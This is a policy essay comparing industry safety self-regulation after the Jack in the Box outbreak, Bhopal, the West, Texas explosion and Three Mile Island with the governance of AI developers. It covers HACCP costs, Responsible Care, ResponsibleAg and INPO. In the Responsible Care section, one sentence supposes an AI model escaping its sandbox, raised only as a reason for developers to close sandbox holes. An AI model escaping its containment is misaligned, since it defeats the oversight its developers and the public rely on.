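In January 1993 a doctor in Washington State reported a cluster of children with a kidney disease that the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 can cause. Health officials soon traced the illnesses to hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*, a report by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists more than 500 laboratory-confirmed infections and four deaths in four western states. All four who died were children. CDC's *Defining Moments in MMWR History* later put the number of people who fell ill at more than 700.

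The bacteria live in the intestines of healthy cattle and can get onto the meat during slaughter. Grinding then carries them from the surface to the inside, where light cooking may not kill them. Jack in the Box had probably undercooked its hamburgers, but the meat was contaminated before it reached the restaurants. Investigators identified six slaughter plants as likely sources but could not tell which was responsible. The public therefore blamed Jack in the Box, whose name it knew, and the company lost millions of dollars.

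### What the restaurants demanded

Jack in the Box hired a safety manager from the poultry industry, suspended its contracts with hamburger suppliers and wrote stricter ones that only two suppliers could meet. *Food Safety Innovation in the United States* (Golan, Roberts and colleagues, 2004) includes a case study of one of them, Texas American Foodservice, which had hired a quality-control expert in 1992 and was already looking for better ways to test meat. As Cohen and Levinthal would predict, the company that could respond fastest already had people who understood the problem.

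Texas American began testing its suppliers' raw beef at least once every 100,000 pounds. It also tested each 3,000-pound batch of ground beef for O157:H7 and sampled finished patties every 15 minutes. When a supplier's beef failed, Texas American told the supplier and tested its meat more intensively. One restaurant chain's contract thus put pressure on slaughter plants that did not deal with it.

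Other large buyers had similar requirements before the law did. *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) cites an informal 1994 survey of nine large food retailers, six of which set their own safety standards for suppliers.

The biggest slaughterers invested in equipment. After the outbreak, Excel, the second-largest American beef company, helped develop a cabinet that kills bacteria on carcasses with steam, and by June 1997 it had installed one in all its beef plants. IBP, the largest, decided to buy the cabinets only after Hudson Foods recalled 25 million pounds of ground beef that August and lost its customers, which suggests that even a very large company may need a second incident before it acts.

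The government's first major step came in 1994, when the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that inspects meat plants, declared O157:H7 an adulterant in ground beef. This made contaminated ground beef illegal to sell. Food Safety News' *Policy Changes Since the Jack in the Box E. coli Outbreak* (2013) reports that industry groups sued, arguing among other things that testing cost too much, and lost.

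### One method and three deadlines

On 25 July 1996 FSIS published a rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, that required every plant to adopt a method some large buyers already demanded. Under HACCP, a plant studies its production line and finds the steps where it can prevent or limit contamination. Chilling is one such step, because bacteria multiply in warm meat. The plant sets a maximum temperature, and staff measure and record the actual temperature. If the chiller gets too warm, they follow a correction planned in advance, such as holding back the meat until someone has tested it. Managers also check from time to time that the whole system works.

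A HACCP plan resembles an AI safety framework, but a meat plant must also keep daily records, which help inspectors tell whether it follows the plan.

FSIS gave smaller plants more time.

| Class | Definition | HACCP deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 or more employees | January 1998 |
| Small | 10 to 499 employees | January 1999 |
| Very small | Fewer than 10 employees, or annual sales below $2.5M | January 2000 |

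Some duties applied to plants of every size from January 1997. All plants needed written cleaning procedures, and slaughter plants had to test for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign that faeces have touched the meat. The rule also capped the share of FSIS samples from slaughter plants and makers of raw ground meat that could test positive for *Salmonella*. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *FSIS Completes Review of PR/HACCP Systems Final Rule*, the rule applies to about 9,000 plants.

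To help plants comply, FSIS published a guidebook and model HACCP plans. Such models are most useful to plants with no specialist to write a plan from scratch, but planning still took work. In Ollinger's survey, the manager of an 18-employee plant said it had needed 19 separate plans because it made so many products. Nine employees met for an hour or two every week or two for 14 months, and the labour cost well over $100,000. This was exceptional, as the average plant spent $7,000 to $9,000 on planning. But a plant making small amounts of many products may need as many plans as a much larger one.

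The complaints continued despite the extra time. A decade after the last deadline, FSIS drafted new guidance to help small plants follow the rule, and Food Safety News' *FSIS Measures Worry Meat Processors* (2010) reported fears that the cost of the guidance would put some of these plants out of business.

Large plants and trade associations had asked for mandatory HACCP but disliked the version they got, according to the trade magazine Meat+Poultry (2006). They may have hoped to raise their rivals' costs, as critics said Anthropic did. Or they may have wanted protection from other companies' accidents, because shoppers who hear of tainted hamburger tend to avoid all unbranded hamburger.

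### The cost per pound

Ollinger and colleagues surveyed 1,725 plants in 2001 and 2002, soon after the final deadline, and 996 responded. The table compares the average cost per pound of meat for the smallest and largest fifths of plants of each type. The one-off costs cover spending since 1996 on buildings, equipment and planning.

| Type of plant | Yearly cost, smallest | Yearly cost, largest | One-off cost, smallest | One-off cost, largest |
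|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3¢ | 0.8¢ | 5.5¢ | 0.9¢ |
| Hog slaughter | 1.6¢ | 0.5¢ | 5.0¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5¢ | 0.4¢ | 1.3¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Cooked-meat processing | 1.8¢ | 0.5¢ | 7.9¢ | 1.9¢ |
| Raw-meat processing | 2.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 2.7¢ | 1.2¢ |

The rule's yearly cost per pound was three to six times as high for the smallest plants as for the largest. But the smallest cattle slaughterers produced an average of 186,000 pounds a year, so their total cost was only a few thousand dollars a year.

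Whether a plant could recover the cost depended on its competitors. A very small butcher selling unusual cuts competes mainly with other small butchers, who all face similar costs, so it can raise its prices. A medium-sized plant selling ordinary boxed beef has to match the prices of very large competitors whose costs hardly rose. Ollinger and colleagues therefore expected medium-sized plants to come under the most pressure, which means a rule that helps only the very smallest firms can miss those in most difficulty.

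FSIS had badly underestimated the total cost. It predicted $1bn to $1.2bn over 20 years, but the survey implied $570m in investment plus $380m a year, which would exceed the prediction within two years. FSIS had counted planning, record-keeping, testing and some equipment, but not the extra workers that plants needed. Even so, the cost was less than 1% of the price of meat, and the USDA estimated the annual health benefits at $1.9bn.

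### Separating the buyers from the rule

The survey also scored each plant's safety effort from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more thorough practices. Among cattle slaughter plants, the gap in scores between small and large plants looks almost the same as the gap between plants whose buyers set safety requirements and plants whose buyers did not.

| Practice | Smallest fifth | Largest fifth | No buyer requirements | Buyer requirements |
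|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Testing | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Hide removal | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Cleaning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Operating procedures | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Small plants came close to large ones on cleaning and procedures but fell well behind on equipment and testing. Cleaning a knife after each carcass costs about the same per carcass at plants of any size. Equipment that heats carcasses can cost more than $1M. Spread over five years, the cost comes to about $1 per animal at the largest plants and more than $1,200 at the smallest, which slaughter fewer than one animal a day.

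The two comparisons are hard to interpret because they are so similar. Big restaurant chains mostly buy from big plants, so a plant with demanding buyers may test more because of its contracts, its size, or both. Plants' earlier practices give a little more information. Among cattle slaughterers, 49% of those with buyer requirements said they had used something like HACCP before the 1996 rule, compared with 23% of the others. But some buyers may have added their requirements later, or chosen plants that were already careful.

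To separate the causes, Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, linked the survey to the government's *Salmonella* tests for 2000. Controlling for plant size and other characteristics, they calculated how contamination would respond if plants changed each kind of safety effort by 20%. Following the required procedures accounted for about a third of the reduction, and actions that managers chose for themselves accounted for two thirds. Contracts with buyers or suppliers made up nearly half of the managers' share, so they had roughly the same effect as the required procedures.

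USDA Economic Research Service's *Regulation, Market Signals, and the Provision of Food Safety* (2017) credits the two-thirds figure to market signals, but some of that credit belongs to the rule because, according to the original study, managers also acted to meet the government's *Salmonella* limits. The estimate also depends on the method, since *The Economic Forces Driving Food Safety Quality in Meat and Poultry* (Ollinger and Moore, 2008) had put the split at about 80% to 20%. Neither study followed plants from before the outbreak, so neither shows how much each kind of pressure changed after 1993.

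Plants also varied widely around these averages. Required procedures accounted for at least half of the control of *Salmonella* at about a quarter of plants, and for all of it at some. In 2001 only about 45% of meat processing plants and 66% of poultry plants had contracts stricter than the government's rules. The rule applied even to plants whose meat was mixed, unlabelled, with other companies' meat. Such plants have little reputation to protect, and their buyers may not know how safe their meat is.

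Buyers also check whether suppliers keep their promises. Ollinger, Muth and colleagues found that plants that had safety audits used more safety technology than plants without them, and that plants audited by both their own auditors and their customers' auditors used the most. Larger plants again used more technology, so this difference may partly reflect size too.

### Which plants closed

Small slaughterers closed more often than large ones while the rule took effect, even after allowing for differences in the plants, their owners and the local supply of animals (Muth, Karns and colleagues, 2002, *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*). *Explaining Plant Exit in the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries*, which compared 920 meat slaughterers, 280 poultry slaughterers and 4,300 processing plants, also found that size affected a slaughter plant's chance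 of closing.

Small businesses close more often than large ones in most industries, so these results do not show that the rule caused the closures. A better test is whether small plants closed more often than they had before the rule. *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation* (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007) compared closures before, during and after the rule's introduction. Small and very small meat slaughterers were more likely to close during the introduction than before it, and less likely to close afterwards.

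One explanation is that the rule made some struggling owners close a few years earlier than they would have anyway. If so, the number of closures over the whole period overstates the lasting damage. Alternatively, the rule may have eliminated the plants that could least afford it, leaving stronger ones that were less likely to close. In poultry, by contrast, Muth and colleagues found little effect on small slaughterers while the rule was being introduced but a possible effect later, so a rule's harm to small firms may appear only after its final deadline.

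Ollinger's survey went out after the last deadline, so it left out plants that had already closed. If the rule was most expensive for those plants, the survey understates its cost to small businesses. As with self-driving cars, closures may also have raised the industry's average standard.

### Did the meat stay cleaner?

The percentage of government samples that tested positive for *Salmonella* gives some evidence about results. The table shows the figures Ollinger and Moore reported from FSIS data.

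| Product | Before the rule | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Hog carcasses | 8.7% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Cow and bull carcasses | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Steer and heifer carcasses | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Young chicken carcasses | 20.0% | 9.1% | 16.3% |

Ground beef, the source of the 1993 outbreak, improved the most and was still improving 12 years later. Chicken lost about two thirds of its early gain, even though chicken plants were under the same rule and poultry plants were more likely than meat plants to have strict contracts. Contamination can rise at a plant even when its HACCP records are in order.

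FSIS warns against comparing years too closely, because weather, season and location affect the results. The figures are good evidence that ground beef became cleaner, but they combine plants of every size, so they don't show that the smallest plants improved as much as the largest.

### A delay or an exemption

Congress treated small farms more leniently in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which covers fresh produce and most other foods except meat. The act exempts farms from most of its produce-safety requirements if they average less than $500,000 a year in food sales, adjusted for inflation, and sell mainly to consumers or to nearby restaurants and shops. Exempt farms must still give customers their name and address, and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw a farm's exemption after an outbreak. Like the revenue thresholds in American AI laws, the exemption has no end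 date.

The farm exemption is easier to defend than one based on revenue alone because it also has a condition about local sales. Contaminated lettuce sold at a local market can sicken only a limited number of people, but a small company's open-weight model can spread worldwide.

In 2011, before the act's produce rules existed, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a *Listeria* outbreak that killed 33 people. The melons reached shops in many states, so the exemption would probably not have covered the farm. An outside auditor paid by the farm had rated its packing operation "superior" that July, shortly before people began to fall ill.

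An outbreak from a small farm is harder to detect, so outbreaks like this one do not show that exempt farms are safe. Even in 1993, when hundreds of people fell ill, CDC thought the other three affected states might have missed the outbreak if Washington had not linked the illnesses to hamburgers. If food from a small farm makes six people ill in six different weeks, their doctors may never connect the cases, and the farm and its neighbours will then have no incident to learn from.

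## Chemical makers after Bhopal and fertiliser dealers after West, Texas

In the deadliest industrial accident on record, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked on 3 December 1984 from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the death toll at between 3,000 and 10,000, and some estimates are much higher.

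Bhopal soon hurt American chemical companies that had no connection to it. Insurers grew reluctant to cover any business involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Those figures start four years before Bhopal, so the disaster may not explain the whole decline. Polls also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little by itself to repair its reputation.

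### A programme without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) had about 180 members, which made most of the country's chemicals. In October 1989 its members approved a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, and the association made participation a condition of membership.

The programme had six codes containing more than 100 practices. They covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, accidents in production, workers' health, transport, and the handling of chemicals by suppliers and customers. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. A company that had promised an "ongoing reduction" of waste could keep that promise by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

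Each year the chief executive signed a report in which the company assessed its own progress, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The CMA could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA was lenient partly because competition law often limits how rivals can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

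The programme's defenders thought that informal pressure would be enough. The CMA held thousands of meetings at which leading companies could share methods with the laggards and embarrass them in front of their peers. King and Lenox raised the opposite possibility, that companies would use membership to hide their inaction. If outsiders can't tell a diligent member from an idle one, the idle member gets the same public credit and can cite its membership after an accident as proof that it wasn't negligent.

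### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of the chemicals that factories emit. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of a mild solvent. Then they estimated each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the estimate.

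From 1990 to 1996, members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a tenth of the typical spread in companies' yearly changes, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method, however, estimates the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. There is no sign that the programme sped up members' progress, and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

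Comparing the years before and after the programme began gives a similar result. Non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two. Perhaps the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. The new public data on emissions may also have put pressure on all the companies.

Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could therefore report real progress every year even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing.

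Comparisons of this kind are difficult because companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut were the most likely to join, members would look bad even if the programme had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*) tried to remove this bias by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that did not directly affect the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might make membership more attractive to Dow, but it would not directly change emissions at Dow's Louisiana plant. The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana.

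Their data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of progress. The exact size of the increase is doubtful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found a smaller increase in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some calculations. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

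### Whether they had fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

This analysis used a different influence on joining, a federal law that required companies to cut their emissions of certain hazardous air pollutants. A company that emitted a lot of these had to clean up anyway, so it could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and gain good publicity by joining. Cutting emissions has little to do with preventing falls and explosions, so this legal pressure should affect accidents only by making membership more likely.

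The table shows accidents per 100 plants a year, from *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides that the two presented on the study.

| Type of accident | Non-members, recorded | Members, recorded | Members, estimated without the programme | Members, estimated with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Production-process accidents and those involving breaches of rules that match the codes | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
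| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that members had 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69.3% fewer, than they would have had without the programme.

That figure is probably too high. It assumes that, without the programme, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually had. The estimates are also inconsistent. Every accident in the second row also belongs in the first, so the rate without the programme can't be higher in the second row (6.70) than in the first (4.31). The main result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant even at that level.

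When the two economists instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they found that the members' had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, which is a little under a third of the recorded rate. Matching can't account for dangers that the data don't record. But both methods suggest that the programme reduced accidents, and even the smaller reduction would be a considerable achievement for one without penalties.

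### How both results can be true

Companies gain more from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution, and prevention often costs less. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Much of the work is getting senior managers to pay attention, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign a yearly report and compare their records at regional meetings. Workers cooperate readily because they are the ones who get hurt.

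Reducing pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a process. The law did not regulate several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company that paid to cut them might get nothing back. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that a voluntary programme works best as a supplement to regulation, because regulation largely determines which of the programme's promises are worth it for companies to keep.

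This suggests that a shared code would do more to make AI developers close holes in their own sandboxes than to make them delay a profitable model to protect people elsewhere, because a sandbox escape embarrasses the company that let it happen.

### What other companies' shareholders gained

The CMA had created the programme partly to stop one company's accident from hurting the rest. To test whether it worked, Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and 735 publicly traded companies with chemical operations. They measured how far other companies' share prices departed from their expected path over five days after each accident.

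Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the Responsible Care programme, the loss was about 1.1%. After the programme began, it was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether the loss had shrunk because investors were forgetting Bhopal, and found no good evidence that it had.

When a member had an accident after 1989, other companies lost less than they would have before. Barnett and King found no other significant improvement, which suggests that an accident at a non-member still threatened everyone. They think members reassured the public by providing information through thousands of plant tours, millions of dollars of advertising and a joint emergency centre that could answer questions quickly.

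Investors may have worried less because members really were having fewer serious accidents. But advertising could also have reassured them without any change inside the plants, and share prices don't show which explanation is right.

When a member's accident failed to alarm investors, a company that had never joined, paid nothing and given no plant tours benefited as much as members did. Companies could therefore free ride by staying out or by joining and changing nothing, and Olson's theory predicts both.

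### What outside audits added

In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by other members, which did not check for breaches of the law. In 2002 it announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. By then the law already required most of what the codes required. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

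Research may have helped bring about the change. According to the Duke Chronicle (2002), the association answered King and Lenox's criticism partly by pointing to a new security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited their work with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

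The new system started in 2005, and all members had to pass their first audit by the end of 2007. They must renew the certificate every three years. Auditors visit each member's headquarters and a selection of its plants to check that it has a system for setting goals, pursuing them and correcting failures, but they do not require any particular level of emissions.

Vidovic and her colleagues used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. Emissions fell in both groups, and certification made no statistically significant difference. These results come from a preliminary draft, but they are what one would expect from an audit of procedures. They also suggest that King's federal report was too favourable, at least about pollution. The American nuclear industry's own body had more power over its members because it could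 take its findings to a regulator that could shut a plant.

### The depot at West, Texas

Responsible Care did not reach the thousands of small businesses that store and sell chemicals without making them. West Fertilizer Company, which supplied farmers around the town of West, Texas, was one of these. On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out in its warehouse, and about 20 minutes later roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 offsite buildings.

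The danger of ammonium nitrate had been known since at least 1947, when a ship carrying it exploded at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. Yet West Fertilizer kept its ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building with no sprinklers.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, spent almost three years investigating the West explosion. Its report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), lists regulatory oversight, hazard awareness, emergency planning, storage and land use as the key issues. Safety News Alert reports that, in its preliminary findings, the Board blamed failures by the company, federal regulators, insurers, emergency responders and local officials. Investigators suspected faulty wiring, an electric golf cart or arson, but never established how the fire started.

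Several of these parties knew part of the story:

- **The owners** had told state and county officials that they stored ammonium nitrate, but had not told the Department of Homeland Security, as the law required.
- **The insurers** had found problems. One stopped covering the company a few years before the explosion because it had not fixed faults that the insurer's inspectors had pointed out. Its replacement apparently did not inspect the depot.
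- **The regulators** had rules that mostly missed the hazard. The federal workplace-safety agency had last inspected the depot in 1985. The Synergist's *CSB* (2016) quotes the Board's description of a "patchwork" of standards, in which neither the workplace agency nor the Environmental Protection Agency adequately covered this fertiliser.
- **The firefighters** were mostly volunteers and did not know enough about ammonium nitrate to recognise that they should retreat.

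West Fertilizer had $1M in liability insurance, but the explosion caused about $230M in losses. Limited liability left other people to bear most of the loss. An insurer with only $1M at stake also has little reason to send inspectors every year.

New rules came slowly. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board counted 80 plants in Texas that stored more than five tons of ammonium nitrate, about half of them fertiliser businesses like the one at West, according to Claims Journal's *Fed Agency Says 80 Dangerous Texas Plants Pose Risk to Public Centers* (2016). Many stood near homes, schools or hospitals. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that state legislators had passed a bill that, in the Board's view, only wrote existing reporting requirements into law. A bill with penalties for improper storage had failed. In July 2021 the Board closed a recommendation it had made to the Texas Department of Insurance,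 recording the outcome as unacceptable action or no response, according to its status summary (2021).

### A shared audit for dealers

The trade associations of fertiliser makers and farm-supply dealers acted faster than the state of Texas. In 2014 they founded ResponsibleAg, a non-profit that arranges safety audits for dealers. An auditor inspects the depot and lists any violations of federal rules on workplace safety, transport, the environment and security. Once the dealer has corrected them, it receives a certificate that lasts three years.

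The scheme suits a small business because specialists do the work that the dealer would struggle to do alone, so a dealer with six employees does not need to employ anyone who reads federal regulations. According to the scheme's own description (ResponsibleAg, 2026), participants can use the audit checklist all year, and experts revise it annually. Participants also get a library of guidance on the violations that federal inspectors find most often.

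CropLife's *ResponsibleAg Celebrates Milestone 2,500 Facility Audit* shows that the scheme attracted many dealers. Nearly 1,300 of the 2,500 depots audited by then had earned a certificate. The rest had presumably not finished their corrections, which suggests the audits found real faults.

It is unknown how many of these depots belonged to small independent dealers rather than large chains, or whether certified depots have had fewer fires. If federal rules do not adequately cover ammonium nitrate, a depot can also pass an audit while storing it dangerously, unless the audit checklist requires more than the rules do.

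### Who joins, and why

King and Lenox also found that larger companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were companies that concentrated on chemicals and companies with well-known names. They measured how well known the names were by asking business students whether they recognised them. In 1990, 130 of the roughly 1,500 companies in their data belonged to the programme, but those 130 owned about a third of the plants.

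In their statistical model, a company that was average in other respects had about a 2% chance of membership with 50 employees and about a 17% chance with 5,000. The larger company's chance was about 15% if none of the students had heard of it and 59% if all of them had. This fits Olson's argument, since a famous company has more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Nash adds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

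Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. They may have wanted help cutting pollution or protection from criticism. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier by comparison. Either way, customers and neighbours could learn little from membership about whether a company was clean.

None of this gave West Fertilizer a reason to adopt voluntary safety measures. Few people outside its county had heard of it, and it could free ride on the industry's reputation. ResponsibleAg lowers the cost of taking part, which should attract dealers who want to be safe but don't know how. A dealer who had lost an insurer by ignoring its inspectors would probably ignore a voluntary audit too. But that dealer still has to buy ammonium nitrate, and a manufacturer could require the audit by selling only to certified depots.

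## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

An insurer in the American nuclear power industry expects every company that runs a nuclear plant to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects the plants, and all of them do. This is probably the best example of safety practices spreading after an accident to nearly every firm in an industry, including utilities with a single reactor.

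### The accident and the missed warning

On 28 March 1979 a fault in the water pumps at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, made one of its two reactors shut down automatically. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

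A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the cooling water at first, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

Companies that ran nuclear plants rarely learned from one another. In Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), officials recalled that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* quotes this history in a chapter on what the oil industry could learn from nuclear power.

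The accident changed that because its costs spread well beyond Pennsylvania. Within weeks, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the other reactors of the same make shut down for changes. The public utility serving Sacramento, California, lost all its nuclear output because its only reactor, Rancho Seco, was among them. Federal law also required every operator to pay a share if damages from an accident at any plant exceeded that plant's own insurance. The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared exposure.

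The president's commission on the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards alongside stricter regulation. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident.

### How the inspections and grades work

INPO visits each site about every two years with a team of around 20. When the Oil Spill Commission described the system in 2011, a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two more on site, where it watches operators handle simulated emergencies. It looks for good practice as well as faults, and its report is not a checklist. INPO shares useful lessons with other plants without naming the inspected site.

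The arrangement gives a small utility access to experts it could not afford to employ. Its own staff also inspect other plants and bring back what they learn. This builds the utility's absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal thought firms acquired mainly through their own work. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

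INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It began assessing overall performance in 1983 because chief executives wanted to know how their plants compared, and it added the numbers later. It tells the utility's chief executive the grade privately. Once a year, INPO's president gathers all the chief executives in a closed room and reveals every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant received a 4 has to explain the problem on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

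The executives have reason to care about the worst plant, since an accident there could hurt them all, and they may offer to lend it staff. INPO also assigns a senior representative to every plant and sends teams to help with particular problems. It made 289 such visits in 2006.

Between inspections, plants report equipment failures and other mishaps to INPO. Each plant sends 30 to 40 reports a year, and the industry as a whole sends more than 2,000. INPO looks for events that could recur at other plants and circulates the lessons. After one plant found damage inside an emergency diesel generator, for example, others could inspect their own generators before they failed. Members must act on the recommendations in INPO's most serious reports, and the next inspection team checks whether they did. A utility with one reactor can learn from about 50 times as many mishaps as it reports.

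### Dues and insurance

INPO charges its members according to how many sites and reactors they have. Its 2010 budget was $99M, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10M (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). At those figures, leaving aside the cost of lending staff, membership pays for itself if it prevents one shutdown per reactor every ten years.

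Insurance gives utilities another reason to belong to INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is owned by the utilities it insures, so they share the cost when one of them damages its plant. NEIL can see INPO's grades and charges lower premiums to the plants that do best. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equally good oversight. No utility has ever tried to leave, and the Oil Spill Commission thought NEIL's board would quickly consider dropping any that did. Because federal rules require plants to carry insurance, losing cover could stop a utility from running its reactor.

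INPO has never suspended a member, and Responsible Care was similarly lenient, but suspension from INPO could put a utility's insurance at risk.

### What happened to the plants

INPO's report gives figures for the whole industry. The first three rows of the table are medians, so half the reactors did worse than those figures.

| Measure | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
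| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Share of possible output available | 63% | 69% | 72% | 83% | About 90% |
| Radiation dose to all workers at a boiling-water reactor, in person-rem | 859 | 723 | 446 | 256 | 129 |
| Injuries per 200,000 hours worked | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Seven thousand hours is roughly a year of operation. The improvement is large and lasted for more than 25 years after the accident. Unlike the small firm in the earlier worked example, a nuclear utility that dropped its safety practices once fear had faded would have lost output and paid more for insurance.

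There can be a group of troubled plants even when the median number of shutdowns is zero. The American Nuclear Society's *WANO/INPO 2012 data show reduced radiation exposure* reports between 62 and 113 shutdowns a year from 2001 to 2012, including those that operators started manually. INPO did not separate its figures by utility size, so they cannot show whether companies with one reactor improved as much as those with many.

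It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the table has no figures from before 1979 and the regulator made reforms at the same time. The NRC lists these reforms, which include at least two resident inspectors at every site and a duty to report serious events immediately. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That supports INPO's claims, though the result depends on an estimate of how the plants would have performed without INPO.

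### Peach Bottom

The best-known case of INPO pressuring a member involved Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. The fullest account is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, which the utility's president, Austin, forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the company and met its leaders, but found them defensive. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 after operators it considered complacent made a series of errors. INPO saw some improvement that October and raised the grade to 4.

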